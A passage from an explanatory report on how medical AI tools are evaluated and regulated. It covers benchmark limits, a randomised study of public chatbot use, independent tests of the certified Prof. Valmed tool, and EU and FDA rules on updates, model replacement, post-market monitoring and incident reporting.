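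The three scientists therefore want evidence that a model grader reproduces doctors' judgements before anyone relies on it, and periodic checks afterwards. One of their examples shows why a single check is not enough. A tool that compares hospital summaries with patients' records agreed with the reference verdict on 93 per cent of sentences in summaries written by a model, but on only 67 per cent in those written by people. Human readers had the same difficulty with the latter. Garcia and colleagues conclude that model graders may complement doctors but should not replace them.

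### Task suites

A hospital that wants help with discharge letters learns little from a model's average score on health conversations. MedHELM, a test suite developed mainly at Stanford University, divides medical work into 121 tasks, validated by clinicians, in five categories: decision support, note writing, communication with patients, research and administration. It combines 35 benchmarks, each with a measure suited to its task, and the hospital can look up the results for note writing separately.

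In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) see this breadth as the suite's main advantage but warn that an overall score hides differences between tasks. The separate tasks may also not resemble the whole job. A model can summarise notes and suggest tests well but still fail when it has to base its suggestions on its own summary.

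Zhao and colleagues show how much a model's performance depends on the type of task. They gave ten models three kinds of item, all in Chinese, and scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Items | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about guidelines | 319 | 0.975 and 0.997 |
| Written cases with a clear question | 852 | 0.292 and 0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports with no stated question | 365 | 0.182 and 0.447 |

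The best model answered only seven more guideline questions correctly than the worst. On the laboratory reports, the models were fairly good at picking out the important findings, averaging 0.77, but averaged only 0.16 for recommending what to do. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches the medical literature, came first on the laboratory reports and seventh on the written cases.

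The models could have understood half or more of the reports and still received these scores. To get points for matching a patient to the evidence, for example, a model had to name a supporting source, so a correct answer without a citation lost points. The three levels also differ in format and marking, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop. But a buyer who saw only the first row would not know how much the models differed on the other two.

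### Expert review of real queries

Doctors' questions are often shorter and messier than benchmark questions and may assume knowledge that the doctor never writes down. Expert reviewers can judge AI systems' replies as they would a colleague's advice, ideally without knowing which system produced them.

Changing the evaluation method can reverse the result. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which general-purpose models beat specialised medical tools on benchmarks. In another, doctors from the relevant specialties graded replies to questions that clinicians had asked while treating patients, and a specialised tool came first. Both results may be right, because a tool can be worse at exam questions but better at finding the guideline a doctor needs. The second study is more relevant to a hospital choosing such a tool.

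Expert review can also compare models with doctors. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study that tested a model against several hundred doctors in a series of reasoning tasks. The study also compared the model's second opinions with doctors' on real cases in the emergency department of a teaching hospital. The model matched or outperformed the doctors at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty. It worked only from text, though, so it could not see that a patient was pale or struggling for breath.

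Results from one set of patients may not apply to another, so a company could truthfully advertise figures that do not hold for other patients. Garcia and colleagues describe a review in which seven radiologists compared chest X-ray reports written by Google's Med-Gemini with the original human reports. In one American collection, they considered 57 per cent of the model's reports on normal images, and 43 per cent of those on abnormal images, at least as good as the originals. In a collection from India, the figures were 96 and 65 per cent. The two collections differed in both their images and the human reports used as the standard.

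### Trials with patients and clinicians

People can make poor decisions even when a chatbot gives them a good reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom use chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

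The researchers gave each participant up to two scenarios and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
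| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without the models | Odds 1.76 times those of people using models | No significant difference |

At those odds, if a third of the people using a chatbot named a relevant condition, nearly half of the people without a chatbot did. People without a chatbot were better at recognising what might be wrong, even though the chatbots had the relevant medical knowledge.

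In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, though in seven of those the user added details later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were right, and users were poor at telling which. The models could also be inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

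Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model got more than 80 per cent of the exam questions right while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

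In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the study's data to estimate where accuracy was lost. Accuracy was about 95 per cent for the models alone, 83 per cent when they answered messages written by participants, 64 per cent when they answered over a whole conversation, and 34 per cent when participants gave the final answer. A benchmark built from real conversations could reveal the first 31 percentage points of the loss. The last 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so testers need human participants to measure them. The exact split comes from a single study and depends on the order of the steps.

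The participants only imagined having symptoms, and most of the conditions were common. The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. Stronger models have more medical knowledge, but the older ones already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when given the full facts. The most helpful improvement would be for models to ask better questions and state their most important advice clearly. Newer models may well do this, and a similar trial could measure the effect.

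Trained health workers can also fail to benefit. Raman and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model assisted health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, and rated the notes written with its help more favourably. But they did not get better at testing the patients who needed it. With only a satisfaction survey, the researchers would have judged the tool a success.

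The choice of comparison group also limits what a trial can prove. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared two structured assistants, which help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment, with an ordinary chatbot that had minimal instructions. This design can show whether the structure helps, but not whether patients prepare better with a chatbot than with pen and paper.

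Randomised trials also tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Only half of the trials specified which version they used, so readers of the rest can't tell exactly which product was tested. They attribute the delay to researchers' choice of models rather than the slowness of trials, because 62 per cent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. They found no extra delay among the few trials of families still under development. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the main analysis appears to treat these trials as if they had tested a recent release from the family even if they used an older one, and because a slow trial may start with a current model that its developer discontinues before publication.

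### Prof. Valmed

In April 2025, *Medical co-pilot* (2025), from the German technology association VDE, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, the tool that answers doctors' questions from a curated database, in class IIb. It did not name the body. VDE described the product as the first AI tool for clinical decision support to reach that class in the EU, and others have called it the first certified product of its kind based on a language model. VDE is not independent of the product, because its health unit helped the company with its quality system and technical documentation, and a testing centre that VDE had founded with the state of Hesse developed the software.

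Two groups of doctors later tested the product themselves. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*, could not find the methods or results of the tests behind the certificate because they were not public. The team used a free trial version of the tool and had no financial relationship with the company.

In June 2025, researchers asked the tool 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, half about facts and half about invented patients. They asked each question four times. Two raters marked the answers independently, a third settled disagreements, and the most frequent rating for each question was counted. The tool answered 76.2 per cent of the questions correctly, 14.6 per cent inaccurately and 6.9 per cent wrongly. It refused to answer the other three, all on how to diagnose brain death. A 95 per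 cent confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from about 68 to 83 per cent.

The researchers had already tested 16 other models or configurations on the same questions. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of these, none of which had searched selected medical sources. It did significantly worse than one, a commercial reasoning model from Perplexity restricted to two neurology websites. The differences from the other seven could be due to chance. Its accuracy was therefore within the range of ordinary commercial tools, and a general product with a well-chosen list of websites could match or beat it.

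*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test, which used 60 written cases, 50 from medical journals and ten based on patients at a Hamburg hospital. The cases included rare diseases that specialists also find difficult. In August 2025, the researchers gave each tool every patient's symptoms, age and sex and asked for possible diagnoses. Three rheumatologists then marked the suggestions without knowing which tool had produced them.

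| Tool | First diagnosis matched | A match among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.0% | 56.7% |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 26.7% | 58.3% |
| Prof. Valmed | 23.3% | 51.7% |

A test of all three tools together indicated that their first diagnoses differed by more than chance would explain. When the researchers compared the tools two at a time and corrected for multiple comparisons, no difference was significant. The gap between first and last place is seven patients, and a study of 60 cases can easily miss a real difference of that size. Prof. Valmed was the fastest, at 20 seconds per case, but it often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the question, such as drug information sheets.

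Neither study shows how the tool performs in a clinic, because no doctor used the answers to treat anyone. In both, the questions or cases had been published before the test, so they may have been in any of the models' training data. The neurology test used American guidelines for a European product, and the rheumatology test used one prompt, entered once per case. The results are still the best public evidence about the product's accuracy in these two specialties, and they give no sign that the certified tool is more accurate than its uncertified competitors.

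The certificate states that the manufacturer's quality system and evidence meet the requirements of device law for the product's stated purpose, but it doesn't report how many neurology questions the product answers correctly or rank it against ChatGPT. Kremer and colleagues explain that certification is meant to make use safe and reliable through risk management, traceability and quality assurance, and that these constraints may slightly reduce a product's benchmark scores. Kirschner and colleagues add that certified tools may also adopt new models more slowly.

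These controls have a value that neither study measured. A certified manufacturer has to investigate complaints, report serious incidents and keep monitoring its product. A doctor who gets dangerous advice from that product therefore knows who is responsible for correcting it. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the refusal to answer questions about brain death may be another safeguard, because a wrong answer could have terrible consequences. A general chatbot answers the same question, but the company behind it has disclaimed medical use.

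But a doctor choosing between the products also needs to know how often each is wrong, which the certificate does not show. Because the product is only in class IIb, the company can lawfully keep its test results private. A hospital can still require the results as a condition of purchase, then test the tool on a few hundred questions from its own doctors before anyone relies on the answers.

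## Changes after approval

The published tests of Prof. Valmed date from the summer of 2025, so they may not apply to the version doctors use now. An evaluation covers one version of a product in one setting, and the software, the patients and medical practice may change afterwards.

| What changes | Example | Who is likely to know first | Legal check before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
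| The product | The maker of stroke software retrains it on new scans | The provider | Yes, if the change is big enough |
| The model inside the product | The supplier of a language model replaces it with a newer one | The model's supplier | Yes, if the change is big enough and the provider learns of it |
| Patients, equipment or practice | A hospital buys new scanners | The hospital | None |

The last kind can cause performance drift, in which software gets less accurate although nobody has altered it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis warning. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that Covid-19 had altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which the software relied on. Rules on product updates would not have caught this problem, because the software had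 not been updated.

### Substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

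CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that under the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer that changes a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

Under device law (Annex IX of the MDR), a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for a change to an approved device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The body decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. This rule fits class III devices best. The body only samples the documentation for class IIa and most class IIb software, so more depends on which changes the manufacturer must report under its contract with the body.

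The two tests overlap only partly. A change that makes stroke software less accurate for one ethnic group matters under both laws, while one that only removes part of the event log might matter only under the AI Act. The law firm Bird & Bird expects the tests to be hard to align (*Navigating the Interplay of MDR and AIA*). The Commission still has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and the Medical Device Coordination Group will wait for them before working out how they apply to devices.

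CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to pick employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification, which would make it the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. If the retailer only lowers the cut-off score on the vendor's settings page, it is unclear whether that counts as a substantial modification, even though it can change who gets an interview as much as retraining would.

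Another of CERRE's examples shows how an update that improves one product can make another work less well. A hospital uses one company's software to estimate the risk of surgery and another's to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The ward software sounds its alarm earlier for patients whom the first product rates as high-risk. The first company then recalibrates its software, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. If fewer of them are now rated as high-risk, the ward alarm will sound later for those who lost that rating. The ward software itself has not changed, but its maker tested it only with the old scores. Each product may still comply on its own. The AI Act requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but each company may be unaware of what the other has changed.

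### The FDA's change control plans

American law normally requires a new 510(k) application for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. A company can avoid some of these applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. Suppose the stroke company expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner:

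1. The company describes the planned change, which is to retrain the model on scans from the new scanner. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), on an earlier version of the guidance, a plan should contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It should state whether the update is manual or automatic, when it will happen, which customers will get it and what they must do.
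2. The company sets out a test protocol, with the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and the procedure for releasing the update. It might promise to use scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to release the update only if the software finds at least 90 per cent of blockages on the new scanner and no fewer than before on the old ones.
3. The company assesses the impact of the change. Retraining for the new scanner could make the software worse on old ones, so the company explains how the protocol would reveal this and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

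The company can release the retrained software without another application only if it passes the tests in the plan. The FDA approves the method in advance but does not see the results before the software affects patients, so a pass mark that is too low can repeatedly let through harmful updates.

The number of authorised plans rose markedly in 2024, mostly for heart and radiology devices, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*. The plans suit these devices because manufacturers can count correct and incorrect outputs. Writing a protocol for a language model that does not yet exist is much harder.

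### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, and Article 43(4) repeats this exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must describe the changes in the technical documentation, and the assessor must have examined them. The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either, so a provider can use one plan for both laws.

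The group's answer concerns systems that keep learning. Much medical software uses a model that stays fixed until the company releases an update, so its provider would have to rely on the general definition. CERRE reads that definition as covering routine recalibration under a plan declared in advance. This seems right, since the words "foreseen or planned" are not limited to learning systems.

The EU has not yet published guidance on what a device maker's plan must contain. The group expects to base the guidance on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which has since finalised its document on these plans (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

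Providers have a reason to make their plans as broad as possible, because changes covered by a plan do not need a new assessment. A notified body should therefore reject a plan that only reserves the right to "improve the model", since it cannot assess a change without knowing what the change is and how the provider will test it.

### When a supplier withdraws the model

A hypothetical class IIb product uses a language model to answer doctors' questions. The provider accesses the model over the internet. The model's supplier announces that it will switch the model off in six months and recommends its successor.

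The provider first checks its plan for changes. If the plan neither names a replacement model nor sets tests for one, switching models is almost certainly a substantial modification, because the new model could alter every answer. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply. Device law already requires the provider to handle the change through its quality system and its notified body.

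| Part of the product | What needs testing again | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Errors, omissions, refusals and consistency, with every question asked several times | The provider, whose results the notified body reviews |
| Search of medical sources | The search and the new model together | The provider |
| Instructions and filters | All of them, because the provider tuned them to the old model | The provider |
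| Security | Attacks that work through the model | The provider or a security firm |
| Use by doctors | Whether they still notice errors, if the answers look different | The provider, with doctors |
| Login and complaint handling | Nothing, if the switch leaves them alone | Nobody |
| Fit with the hospital's own work | A sample of its doctors' questions | The hospital |

The provider should put the same questions to both models while both are still available. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong. If they share 30 of these errors, the new model corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones. The overall improvement could be due to chance, and doctors who have learned where the tool is weak will not expect the 20 new errors. If one of those is a tenfold overdose, the provider needs to fix it before the switch, even if the new model is better on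 average.

If testing and review take longer than six months, the provider has to suspend the product, because it can't lawfully keep the service running on an unassessed model. Article 25 does not oblige a supplier to keep a model available. The provider's best protection is the written agreement with the supplier that Article 25(4) requires, which could guarantee a year's notice and continued access for comparison tests. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this article punishable by fines, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

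The provider can keep using the old model only if it holds a copy, for example because the model's weights are public, or if it has paid the supplier to continue running it. In that case there is no modification, and the certificate remains valid until it expires or the notified body withdraws it. The provider must still monitor the product, fix security holes without the supplier's help, and show that the risks are acceptable by the current state of the art, which gets harder as better models appear. The plan should also cover adding new guidelines to the tool's database, because this changes the tool's answers.

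The EU's transitional rule for products already on sale gives providers another reason to keep an old model. Replacing the language model after 2 August 2028 would probably count as a significant design change and bring the whole product under the high-risk rules, so a provider could postpone a useful upgrade to avoid the extra work.

### Monitoring products in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027, rather than prescribe a template as originally intended. A device manufacturer can add the AI Act's elements to the monitoring plan it already has under device law.

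One hospital sees too few cases to detect a decline in performance quickly. Suppose stroke software that normally misses 5 per cent of blockages starts to miss 15 per cent. A hospital that sees 60 patients with blockages a year would expect nine misses instead of three. It could probably detect that difference after a year, but not after a month. A provider that collects results from 50 hospitals of that size sees 60 cases in about a week.

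Pooling the data from all 50 hospitals works well for detecting a faulty update, which affects every customer at once, but badly for detecting a problem caused by one hospital changing its scanners, because the other 49 hospitals' results mask it. The provider should therefore watch the pooled results after each update, and each hospital should test the software again whenever it changes its own equipment. Both also need to know the patients' correct diagnoses. Counting alerts is easier but not enough, because the number of alerts can stay steady while the software misses more patients.

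### Incident reports

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Companies report injuries and deaths through the MDR's own system, which has the same two deadlines. The MDR also covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm, so a company may have to report a blockage that its software missed even if a radiologist noticed it in time.

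These duties depend on somebody connecting the harm with the software. If the software misses a tumour and a doctor finds it two years later, the hospital may blame the radiologist or bad luck. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports to the FDA about devices with AI. They judged that 108 possibly involved the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell. They could not count faults that nobody reported, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence that a product is safe.

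Reports would be more useful if they included the software version, the input and the output. The logs that the AI Act requires could supply some of this information, if the hospital keeps them and an investigator can see them.

### How quickly updates should reach patients

Critics of slow reviews argue that certification ties doctors to outdated models. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, delaying it for review also harms patients. Doctors may also turn to a newer, uncertified chatbot and lose the controls that certification was meant to provide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and model providers, but it acknowledges that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

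The case for reviewing updates is that a newer model is not better at everything, and that a faulty update reaches every hospital at once. A radiologist's mistakes, by contrast, harm one patient at a time, and colleagues may notice them.

How long it is worth delaying an update for review depends on how often updates make the tool worse and how quickly someone would notice. Suppose a tool answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 6 per cent wrong. A good update cuts this to 5 per cent, while a bad one raises it to 9. Each month's delay of a good update causes 1,000 extra wrong answers, and each month with a bad one causes 3,000. If bad updates would go unnoticed for six months, a one-month review that catches them all prevents more errors than it causes when more than one update in 19 is bad. If monitoring would expose a bad update within a month, that threshold rises to one in four.

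The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not, but it shows that the case for fast updates depends on good monitoring. Companies that want less review before release should therefore have to show that they can detect a bad update quickly and return to the previous version. A company can't return to the previous version if its supplier has switched off the old model.

CERRE similarly wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. CERRE's series had support from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that reading. But the paper also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a point would go unnoticed individually but lower it by five points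 in total. The check would add work for providers, though much less than a full assessment of every update.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on regulating generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA 2026). It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. For generative products, a plan with fixed tests for a replacement model looks more promising than requiring a full review each time the model is replaced or requiring no review at all. The provider would need a large set of questions that the model's supplier has never seen, limits on dangerous errors as well as on average error, and a gradual release that starts with a few hospitals.
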